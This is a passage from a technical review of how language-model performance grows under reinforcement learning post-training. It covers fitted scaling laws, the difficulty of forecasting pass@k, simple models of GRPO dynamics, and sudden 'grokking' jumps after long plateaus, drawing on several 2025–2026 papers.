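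Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues report an R² above 0.99 "on average" (an R² of 1 would mean the curve accounts for all the variation in the scores). This figure probably describes fits to the average score across the five benchmarks. When the scores were fitted against GPU-hours, no single benchmark had an R² above 0.987, and the lowest values were around 0.85.

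The two laws' predictions diverged after step 200. The mathematics run stayed close to the log-linear forecast. The run that included programming problems began to level off. For that run, the log-sigmoid curve was more accurate for the mathematics tests, planning and the average score, while the log-linear law overestimated performance by a growing margin. Although both runs started from the same model and shared most of their training problems, a good fit to the first 200 steps didn't show which law would hold for the next 150.

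Over this range, forecasts were reliable for the mathematics benchmarks but less reliable for programming and planning. The difficulty may not be programming itself, since Khatri and colleagues trained one model jointly on mathematics and programming, and their extrapolations held for both. Their programming test used held-out problems of the kind the model was practising, whereas LiveCodeBench and ACPBench come from outside the training data. It is easier to forecast how well a model will do on the kind of problem it practises than how far that skill will transfer to other kinds.

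The fitted ceilings from these shorter runs deserve particular caution. For the mathematics run, the best fit put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, on both MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, with compute measured in steps, it also put the midpoint at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the fitted data. For the run with programming problems, fits to the same LiveCodeBench scores put the ceiling at 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in steps. Both curves pass close to the measured scores, but a ceiling that changes by about 10 points with the choice of unit is very weak evidence of the model's limits.

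### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

The laws so far extend a single run. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also try to forecast how a large model will learn from the training of smaller ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and repeated each configuration three times. Their law concerns the error rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

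log L = −k × log C + E

Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If k is 0.1 and the error rate is 60%, ten times the compute reduces the error rate to about 48%, and a hundred times reduces it to about 38%. Accuracy therefore rises from 40% to about 52% and then to about 62%. Each tenfold increase adds fewer percentage points than the last, but accuracy keeps rising toward 100% instead of leveling off below it.

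The learning efficiency k depends on the number of parameters, N:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

A larger model learns more from each increase in compute, so k rises with model size. It can't exceed Kmax, and it reaches half that value at size N0. Tan and colleagues estimated k for the 72-billion-parameter model using only the models up to 32 billion parameters, and the estimate closely matched the larger model's actual training. Their equations give a formula for k but not for E, which sets the height of the line, so this is more a forecast of how fast the larger model improves than of the score it will reach.

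In these experiments, the benefit of model size diminished beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could be trained for more steps with the same compute. The Qwen2.5 series has no model larger than 72 billion parameters, so the experiments couldn't show whether k levels off as the formula implies.

This law conflicts with the results of Khatri and colleagues over long runs. It is a power law with its ceiling fixed at 100%. The power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their 100,000-hour run also put the ceiling at 100%, but the run later levelled off near 65%. Both laws may still describe their own data well. Tan and colleagues say that learning efficiency stays nearly constant during "the rapid performance ascent", and a run that stops during its ascent can't show where performance would level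 off. The evidence for their formula is therefore stronger as a description of how models of different sizes improve than as a prediction of where they level off.

What a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on its pretraining. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models. The same form of law fitted with an R² above 0.99, but the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 steps on the same mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, while Gemma rose only from 25.9% to 28.4%.

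*Understanding reasoning from pretraining to post-training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relates the return on additional RL compute to pretraining and also uses a log-linear law. A developer could, in principle, use a formula that accounted for pretraining to judge whether a given base model is worth the expense before reinforcement learning starts. The comparison of Qwen and Gemma shows why a curve fitted to one base model can't be used this way for another, even one of similar size.

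### Why pass@k is harder to forecast

All of these laws describe the average pass rate. Another group, Cheng, Xie and colleagues, found in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a guide to allocating compute in reinforcement learning, that this average was predictable with the usual rewards of 0 and 1. They had difficulty fitting pass@k and worst@k (the share of problems on which all k attempts are correct), which they attribute to "objective shift". Training rewards the average result of single attempts and doesn't directly optimize pass@k.

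Two models can have the same average pass rate but very different pass@4 and worst@4. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time would have an average pass rate of 0.5, and so would a model that always solves one and never solves the other. But the first would have a pass@4 of about 0.94 and a worst@4 of about 0.06, while both measures would be 0.5 for the second. If training turned the first model into the second, the average pass rate would stay flat while pass@4 fell by almost half.

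At large values of k, the result may also depend on a few rare successes. When Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each question on the 2024 AIME, the Qwen base model solved 27 of the 30 at least once, and the model trained on mathematics solved 25. The base model had answered one of the two lost questions correctly three times in 1,024 attempts, and the other once. On the 2025 AIME, the same training raised the number solved from 23 to 25. A smooth formula is unlikely to predict changes that depend on so few correct answers, and sampling again might reverse some of them.

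Because of these difficulties, the *IsoCompute Playbook* focuses on predicting good settings instead of scores. Its main question is how many rollouts to generate for each problem when the total number is limited. With few rollouts per problem, performance rose quickly and then levelled off. With more, it rose more slowly but kept improving for longer. The best number therefore grew with the compute budget, following another S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off. On the easier problems, 2,048 rollouts per problem did no better than 512.

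Even this rule depended on the measure. On problems that the base model solved 30 to 60% of the time, maximizing worst@4 took more rollouts per problem than maximizing pass@4. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, maximizing pass@4 took more. The best way to spend a given budget therefore depends on whether a developer wants a dependable model or one that finds rare solutions.

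The guide also explains why forecasting is harder in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, where the text stays the same. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so every update changes what it learns from next. The researchers got regular trends only after finding what they call a "healthy" recipe for each set of problems. For example, a term in the training objective that keeps outputs varied helped on the easier problems but could make training unstable on the hard ones.

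Their analysis also smooths the results by keeping only the points at which a run reaches a new best score, since temporary drops make the fit noisier. This is reasonable for finding the best score achievable with a given budget, but the resulting curves can't show whether a model got worse for a while during training.

### What the next point costs

If growth is log-linear, even a reliable forecast may be discouraging. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that log-linear gains imply that each further point of accuracy requires steeply more compute. Cheng and colleagues fitted such a line to their mathematics run, in which accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Each additional point therefore required increasing the total compute by about 19%. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the next point would take about 770 more. Thirty points later, if the line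 held that far, a single point would take about 155,000 GPU-hours. On LiveCodeBench, where the slope was much shallower, each point required more than twice the previous total.

A ceiling makes the problem worse. In the invented run at the start of this section, with B = 1, the rise from 0.30 to 0.31 takes about 130 GPU-hours, while the rise from 0.59 to 0.60 takes about 62,000. No amount of compute gets the model to 0.61.

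One reply is that developers can move to a better curve. Khatri and colleagues found that Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. They also sped up training by having some processors generate new attempts while others computed updates, which reduced idle time. Such improvements can offset the rising cost, but developers have to keep finding new ones, and a larger model is also more expensive to pretrain and run.

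Reinforcement learning (RL) also began by using little compute relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run at 3.75% of what the company had used for pretraining. A tenfold increase would have brought that to less than 40%, which a developer might readily accept for 10 or 20 more points. A hundredfold increase would have required nearly four times as much compute as pretraining. The same paper reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, so within a few generations of models, developers can reach the point where RL no longer uses little compute relative to pretraining.

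Another objection is that the value of a point of accuracy varies. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, a model that is 99% reliable on each step completes it about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time. A gain of less than one point per step more than doubles the success rate on the whole task, which might justify a great deal of compute. Needing a lot of compute for each point is therefore weaker evidence of poor returns, but the amount of compute needed stays the same. Ord's argument still holds under the log-linear law for a developer who simply extends the same run, and it is stronger if accuracy has a ceiling.

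### What a forecast covers

Most of the evidence for predictability comes from forecasts in which the base model, training data and recipe all stayed the same. Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed base model and fixed training data. Their recipes had different ceilings, so the formula also depends on keeping the recipe fixed. Tan and colleagues let the model vary, but only in size and within one family.

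A developer can keep the data the same without an endless supply of new problems. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the model saw each problem. Results hardly changed with up to 25 repetitions, but with 100 the model began to overfit, learning the training problems at the expense of new ones. A developer who extends a run by repeating a small set of problems may eventually be training under different conditions from those used to fit the curve.

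A forecast also applies only to the test it was made for. In some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection continued to rise. In Tan and colleagues' study, training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely affected programming, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. An accurate forecast for held-out mathematics problems would not have predicted the results on these other tests.

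Large developers often change the recipe during a run. DeepSeek, for example, doubled the length cap after 8,200 steps of R1-Zero's training. In the ScaleRL experiments, changing the length cap moved both the ceiling and the midpoint of the curve. A curve fitted to R1-Zero's first 8,200 steps would have forecast scores under the old cap, so the later scores could not have tested that forecast.

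## Why does the average rise smoothly when single problems can flip?

The laws in the previous section describe averages over many problems, so we can infer little from them about any one problem. An average can rise smoothly even if each problem goes abruptly from almost never solved to almost always solved, as long as these jumps happen at different times. A very simple model of reinforcement learning shows why single problems might jump like this.

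### One problem and two strategies

Suppose a model has only two strategies for a problem, a right one that always earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one that always earns 0. It uses the right one with probability p, so p is also its pass rate. A single adjustable number, θ, sets p. It is the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), so θ = 0 means a pass rate of 0.5 and θ = −4.6 means one of about 0.01.

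Plain policy gradient is the update described in the first section, without the division by the standard deviation. After each attempt, it changes θ by the advantage multiplied by a slope, which measures how much the log-probability of that attempt depends on θ. For the right strategy, the advantage and the slope are both 1 − p. For the wrong one, both are −p. The product is positive either way, so successes and failures both push θ up. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average update:

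dθ/dt = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Here t is the amount of training on this problem, in units that depend on the learning rate. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p²(1 − p)²

A low pass rate p slows learning for two reasons. Successes are rare, so the average update is small. The same change in θ also has less effect on the pass rate. Adding 0.1 to θ raises a pass rate of 0.5 to about 0.525, but raises a pass rate of 0.01 to only about 0.011.

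While p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = p², so a problem with starting rate p0 needs about 1/p0 units of time to leave its plateau, or 100 units for a starting rate of 0.01 and 10,000 for 0.0001. In the second case, about half the wait passes while the rate doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, a change no ordinary test would detect. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 then takes only about 27 units, which would look like a vertical line on a chart of all 10,000.

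DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here is √(p(1 − p)). The equation becomes

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^1.5

and the wait falls to about 2/√p0.

| Update rule | Wait from 0.01 | Wait from 0.0001 | Climb from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 100 | 10,000 | 27 |
| GRPO | 20 | 200 | 11 |

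A higher learning rate could make up some of the difference for the plain rule, so comparing numbers within a row is safer. When the right strategy is 100 times rarer, the wait is 100 times longer under the plain rule but only 10 times longer under GRPO.

The GRPO figures use a standard deviation calculated from the true value of p. In practice, the software estimates it from a group of attempts. When p is 0.0001, the true standard deviation gives a success an advantage of about 100, but a lone success in a group of 16 gets only about 3.9. This smaller advantage lengthens the wait from 200 units to about 2,600, so GRPO helps least with the rarest successes.

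*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives the plain update for any number of possible answers. With two answers, giving each its own adjustable score doubles the speed of learning but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also treats GRPO's average update as a differential equation, an approximation that is accurate when the learning rate is small. Actual training is more erratic than the average. At a pass rate of 0.0001, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts includes a success, so the first success could come at very different times in two otherwise identical runs.

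### Flips without a long wait

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO differently and finds sudden changes that need no long plateau. He divides training into rounds and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, subject to a penalty for moving away from the original model. After a round, the log-odds of success are

original log-odds + 1/(β√(p(1 − p)))

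where p is the pass rate before the round and β is the strength of the penalty. (Mroueh also adds a tiny constant under the square root so that the formula works at 0 and 1.)

With an original pass rate of 0.01 and a penalty β = 1, a single round raises the pass rate above 0.99. With β = 5, the pass rate rises to 0.07, falls to 0.02 and settles near 0.03. Whether a problem flips depends on both the penalty and the starting rate. The flip is this fast partly because of Mroueh's assumption, under which one round can stand for many gradient steps.

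Mroueh also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tracked a few randomly chosen test questions during training. The average pass rate over all 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some of the tracked questions rose quickly to 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero barely moved. Each measurement used 50 attempts, so chance alone gives a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points, which may account for some of the oscillation. The questions behaved very differently from one another while the average rose, but Mroueh tracked too few to show how common sudden flips were.

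### Adding up many sudden rises

The two-strategy model may also explain how abrupt changes produce a smooth average. The following calculation illustrates this but is not fitted to any real run.

If 1,000 problems have starting pass rates spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.00001 to 0.1, a quarter of them start between 0.01 and 0.1, another quarter between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on. Under plain policy gradient, the problems that have flipped by time t are roughly those that started above 1/t. The model therefore solves about 250 problems after 100 units of training, 500 after 1,000 and 750 after 10,000. The average pass rate grows log-linearly, rising about 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training, even though very few problems are partway through flipping at any moment.

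Each flip adds only a tenth of a point to the average, too little to notice. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each flip would add more than 3 points, but random variation between attempts could easily hide it.

The shape of the average depends on how the waiting times vary between problems. If the logarithms of the waiting times follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the average follows the log-sigmoid law exactly. Problems that the model never learns would keep the ceiling below 100%. In the standard ScaleRL run, where B was 1.92, the middle four-fifths of the gain came over about a tenfold increase in compute. If sudden flips caused that curve, most of the waiting times lay within a factor of about ten.

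The average would jump if most problems had nearly the same waiting time. This is more likely for a test made up of one kind of puzzle than for a broad collection of mathematics problems.

The illustration assumes that each problem gets the same amount of training and that the starting pass rate alone determines how long a problem takes to flip. Above all, it assumes that practice on one problem neither helps nor harms another. That can't be true of R1-Zero, which saw a typical question only once or twice. With 16 attempts each time, it would probably never have found a solution to a question with a starting pass rate of 0.001, so any improvement on such a question must have come largely from practice on others. The model can improve on held-out problems only in this way.

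It may therefore be better to treat each "problem" in the calculation as a group of problems that require the same skill. Shared learning could make the average smoother, because progress on easy problems may gradually raise the pass rates of harder ones. It could also make the average less smooth if one new skill makes hundreds of problems solvable at once.

### A theory based on the choice of strategy

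Cheng and colleagues, who tested the log-linear and log-sigmoid laws on their own runs, also offer a theory of why those laws fit. Their theory does not rely on averaging over many waiting times. It treats a chain of thought as two steps: the model chooses a strategy from a fixed library, then produces an answer that depends on that choice. Training can change both how strongly the model prefers each strategy and how well it carries it out.

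The derivation of the laws considers a single training problem and assumes that the model's skill stops improving after a certain point. It also assumes that from then on the model has no preference among the valid strategies, or among the invalid ones, so only the total probability of choosing a valid strategy can change. Finally, it assumes that a better choice on the training problem carries over to every problem in the benchmark.

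Under these conditions, both laws approximate the benchmark score over a limited range. The error grows with the square of the range's width, and Cheng and colleagues calculate that it stays below 1% for ranges of up to 30 points, such as a rise in the probability of a valid strategy from 0.3 to 0.6. This helps explain why the laws fit over short ranges, but because a straight line approximates any smooth curve with this kind of error, it gives little reason to expect a run to follow either law over a long range. The result also leaves out the early period, when the model is still getting better at carrying out its strategies.

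The theory's starting point has some experimental support. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after training on mathematics. They collected 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions and used a language model to identify the strategy in each answer. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a form of binary search in all 16 answers.

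However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may not have created those strategies, because a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would still be absent from all 16 answers in 44% of cases.

### Choosing a strategy and getting better at it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) separated choosing a strategy from skill in carrying it out by controlling which strategies their model had seen. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. In half of the problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. Working forwards through the operations suits the first kind, and undoing them one by one suits the second.

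The researchers fine-tuned separate versions of the model on worked examples with 2 to 5 operations, which used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9 operations. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems of this harder kind.

| Strategies in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
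| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that had seen both strategies at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it was matching the strategy to the kind of problem. It kept getting better at carrying out the strategies for much longer, in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps.

Skill also improved where the model had no choice to make. The backward-only model rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems with an unknown starting value, but stayed at about 12% on the others. Reinforcement learning produced this improvement only when the training included harder problems. After training on only problems with 2 to 5 operations, the backward-only and forward-only models got slightly worse on longer ones.

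This experiment shows how a rapid change and a slow one can combine in the same accuracy curve. The rapid change was visible in the average because a single decision about which strategy to use for which kind of problem affected hundreds of problems at once. There was no long plateau before it because the model already chose the right strategy about half the time. The two-strategy model also has no wait when the starting rate is 0.5. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore tested how quickly a model selects a common strategy, not how long it takes to find a rare one. They tested only one small model on artificial problems.

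### Which problems improve?

If a problem's starting pass rate determined how long a model took to learn it, that rate should also predict which problems the model will learn. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with 18 training runs based on two small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The study selected problems that each base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of 256 attempts, and measured how much their pass rates had risen after training.

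The starting pass rate correlated only weakly with the average gain, at 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. The pass rate of a larger model from the same family correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45.

Mostly the same problems improved in independent runs from the same base model, so the gains were not simply random. From this consistency, Duan estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. But on problems that both base models could sometimes solve, the correlation between the two models' gains was only 0.25. Labels for a problem's topic, number of steps and need for a key insight explained almost nothing. Whether a problem was learnable depended mostly on its relation to the particular base model.

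These results count against the simplest version of the two-strategy model, though less than the low correlations suggest. Duan looked only at problems with low starting rates, and a relationship is harder to detect over such a narrow range. It is also hard to tell a pass rate of 0.004 from one of 0.008 with 256 attempts. The problems were also held out, so the model never trained on them directly.

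The average can rise smoothly as long as waiting times vary widely across problems, whatever the cause. Starting pass rates don't have to predict those times well. Gains would also be spread over the run if some problems benefited more than others from practice on other problems. Duan compared pass rates before and after training, so we can't tell from the study whether the gains came at different times or whether any were sudden.

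The best predictor of which problems would improve was the result of another training run from the same base model. The gains of one existing checkpoint had an average correlation with those of a new run of 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second. For the best measure taken from the base model itself, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.17. A developer who has already trained a base model once can therefore partly predict which problems will improve the next time, but doesn't have this evidence for a new base model.

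### Losses that the average hides

In the two-strategy model, a pass rate never falls. In real models it can, because they use the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one can harm another. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked such declines in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems.

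Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two other mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, a change that would be missed by tracking pass@1 alone.

Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number went from solved to unsolved, and these losses accumulated as training continued. Chance would account for some of the changes in both directions, because a model that can solve a problem only rarely may still fail all 256 attempts.

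Chen and colleagues then got stronger evidence by changing the training itself. In one experiment, the model learned only from problems on which all 8 of its attempts had failed. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so it would teach the model nothing when every attempt fails. They instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made the failed attempts less likely and left more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the difficult benchmarks. When the model learned only from problems it already solved more often, pass@256 could fall, and it fell further when the training problems had higher success rates.

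They attribute the losses to continued practice on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds in one of 8 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. Further training can make its answers more reliable, but it also shifts probability toward the solutions the model already favours and away from rarer ones that other problems may need.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

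Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what a base model can do. Yue and colleagues take the fall in pass@256 as evidence that training mostly reweights the model's existing abilities without adding to them. Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, for the opposite result, that longer training broadened the range of problems a model could solve.

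Changes in average pass@k can't settle whether a model has gained new abilities. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can gain them while its average pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems outweigh the gains. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k can also rise without any new strategy, if training makes a rare one more common. If a model uses a valid strategy with a probability of 0.0001 per attempt, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.01, the model will almost always use it at least once, and the problem will appear newly solvable.

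In their own runs, the direction of the change depended on the task. On BoxNet, a test whose problems Qwen3-14B-Base rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 by about 6 points, to 9.9%, and pass@1024 by 17 points, to 51%. The same training lowered pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests, a programming benchmark.

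The distinction between existing and new abilities is partly a matter of degree. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, and that includes correct solutions. Researchers usually call an ability "existing" if it appears within the number of attempts they can practically run.

In the two-strategy model, reweighting alone produces the sharpest jumps. A new ability, meanwhile, can develop slowly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a model trained on examples with two linked problems could learn, through reinforcement learning, to solve chains of three to five. A model that had practised only the separate skills made no progress on the chains.

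The dispute matters more for predicting what will improve than for explaining why the average rises smoothly. If training only reweights answers the base model can already produce, researchers can in principle find out in advance what might improve by sampling that model heavily. This may be impractical, since a 95% chance of seeing a solution with a probability of 0.0001 requires about 30,000 attempts at that one problem. If training creates abilities by combining others, the new abilities may not appear in the base model's answers, and researchers would have to track the component skills instead.

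The evidence from short runs on small models fits reweighting better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new patterns of reasoning, and much of the change Cheng and colleagues measured was a narrower use of strategies the base model already had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on difficult problems can go beyond reweighting. Large developers train for many times as long, so results from a few hundred steps are weak evidence about their runs.

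### How developers make training smoother

Developers also choose which problems a model learns from, which can remove some of the long waits. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI first had the model attempt each problem 16 times. If the pass rate was between 0.05 and 0.8, the model completed a group of 128 attempts. Microsoft AI then trained on the problem only if the pass rate in the full group was between 0.1 and 0.8, which means 13 to 102 successes.

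The company says it uses the second filter because groups with nearly identical results provide little useful signal. Without any filter, most of a model's training can go to problems it has nearly mastered. In the run by Chen and colleagues, problems solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts made up 16% of the training weight at first and 64% by the end.

In the two-strategy model, the filter also removes the long plateau from direct training, because a problem enters the training set only after its pass rate reaches about 0.1. The pass rate then takes about 20 units of time to reach 0.8 under the plain rule and about 8 under GRPO. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 would produce about one success in 128 attempts and almost never qualify. At first, its pass rate can rise only through practice on other problems. As the model improves, mastered problems leave the training set and harder ones replace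 them.

This filter probably makes progress steadier, but Microsoft AI gives no comparison with an unfiltered run to show by how much. It may also prevent the model from learning solutions it finds only very rarely. The pass rate on the training problems can't be used to measure progress, because the filter keeps it between 0.1 and 0.8 however capable the model becomes.

Other parts of Microsoft's recipe guard against sudden losses. After every step, the software adjusts how much an update may raise the probability of unlikely tokens, to keep the randomness of the model's output near a target. A separate limit prevents extreme differences between the old and new probabilities from producing huge updates. Microsoft AI had found that such updates could be catastrophic.

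When a run collapsed anyway, the company collected about a million successful chains of thought from it, fine-tuned an earlier model on them and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Returning to an older checkpoint often didn't work, because the weights had begun to go wrong many steps before the scores fell. The company's chart of the full rise in STEM scores shows these collapses as sudden drops, which became less frequent as its methods improved. Its log-linear curve is therefore evidence only of what reinforcement learning can do with careful filtering and repeated repairs.

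## When does reinforcement learning produce a real jump?

Filters like Microsoft's leave out the problems that a model almost never solves. A real jump is most likely on those problems, but training on them may teach the model nothing, because a group of attempts gives no signal if all of them fail. By the pass@k formula, a group of 16 attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.001 has only a 1.6% chance of including a success. With 128 attempts, the chance is about 12%.

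The odds are much better if many problems need the same missing skill. A training step with 48 such problems and 16 attempts at each has 768 attempts in total. At a pass rate of 0.001, more than half of these steps would include a success, and what the model learned from it could help with the other 47 problems. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this effect in an artificial world of simple games. Whether a model learned a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that included a success with that action, which researchers can estimate before training. Successes under any of the games' rules strengthened the same mechanism, so the model improved suddenly and under all the rules at once.

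*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, when only the final outcome earns a reward, any training method may in the worst case need exponentially many scored attempts to improve significantly on the base model. The proof doesn't establish how often real tasks are this hard.

### A plateau of 450 steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example of a jump. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. The player has to build a factory that accepts some robots and rejects others, using parts that remove a colour from the front of the tape or add one to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions during pretraining.

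The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters and solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that result covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its average pass rate was probably below 0.00023.

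Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit, setting the reward to the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of its attempts were complete solutions. Starting from a checkpoint of this warm-up, they again rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts. Then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole family. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors, so the plateau lasted roughly 32 hours.

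The success rate may have been rising during the plateau. A hundredfold increase, from 0.01% to 1%, is hard to see on an ordinary chart. With the 768 attempts per step used in this experiment, that increase would mean going from about one success every 13 steps to almost eight per step.

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term from earlier work on small networks that memorised their training examples and only much later began to solve new ones. The resemblance is loose, because those networks already did well on their training examples during the plateau, while Sun and colleagues' model was failing even its training puzzles.

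### Repeats, shortcuts and failures

The same pattern appeared when Sun and colleagues trained a different model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS, and when they trained the original model on another family, REGEX. It also appeared on a more familiar programming task, in which the model writes a simulation of balls bouncing inside moving containers. The base model could solve a few of the easiest problems in this task, so training needed no warm-up. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200, even though the training set mixed six kinds of simulation. They attribute the jump to the model learning to write stable code for collisions, which all six kinds need.

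These repeats make it unlikely that the jump was specific to one model or puzzle. They are weaker evidence of how long a plateau lasts, because the published settings list a single random seed, and when successes are this rare, luck could change the waiting time considerably.

Two methods made the jump happen sooner, but both had drawbacks. The first added up to three of the model's own earlier solutions when a puzzle came up again, but the model then took longer to become reliable. The second showed the model which test cases it had failed and let it continue. This made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution anyway.

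Practice on some, but not all, other puzzles could replace the warm-up. The researchers first trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, two families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. After REGEX, the model almost completely mastered HAS, but after COMPR it made little progress. REGEX puzzles, like HAS puzzles, involve looking for patterns of colours, while COMPR puzzles treat the colours as digits of a binary number.

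The warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND. The partial score rose slightly, then levelled off, and the model never found a complete solution.

Partial credit had a different effect in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. In all three repetitions, rewarding only exact answers gave the worst results of three types of reward, even when the researchers scored the model on exact answers. Rewarding answers that shared words with the correct one produced most of the gains. For Sun and colleagues, partial credit was useful only as preparation. The difference may be that an answer with most of the right words is nearly correct, while a factory that handles most test cases may use a design that can never handle them all. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training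 of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that initially has a negligible probability if the reward is correct and detailed enough.

### What the model could do after the jump

Sun and colleagues tested the bouncing-ball skill on problems the model hadn't seen in training. The model had trained only on the easiest level, where it now solved 70 to 85% of new problems. It solved 50 to 75% at the next level, 15 to 50% at the one after that, and less than 10% of the hard problems.

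After training, the model often solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity, compared with almost none before. The researchers suggest that programming makes combining features easier, because a model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new method.

The model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a new idea. In these problems, the starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path forever, and the model had to recognise the repeating pattern. The jump therefore gave the model a method it could adapt and combine, but not a general understanding of moving objects.

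### How easier tasks prepare the way for harder ones

*RL Grokking Recipe* shows that plateaus and jumps happen but doesn't explain how long a plateau lasts. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* derives an answer for a much simpler task, in which a small network receives a starting state and a list of L operations and must work out the final state. The network can already perform each operation, but it has to learn which one on the list to apply at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is right.

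If the network gets each step right with probability s, it completes a task of L steps with probability about s^L. The following table shows the effect for three task lengths, assuming the same s for each.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% |

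Between the second and third rows, the network's success rate rises by only 9 percentage points on single steps, but from almost zero to nearly two-thirds on the longest task.

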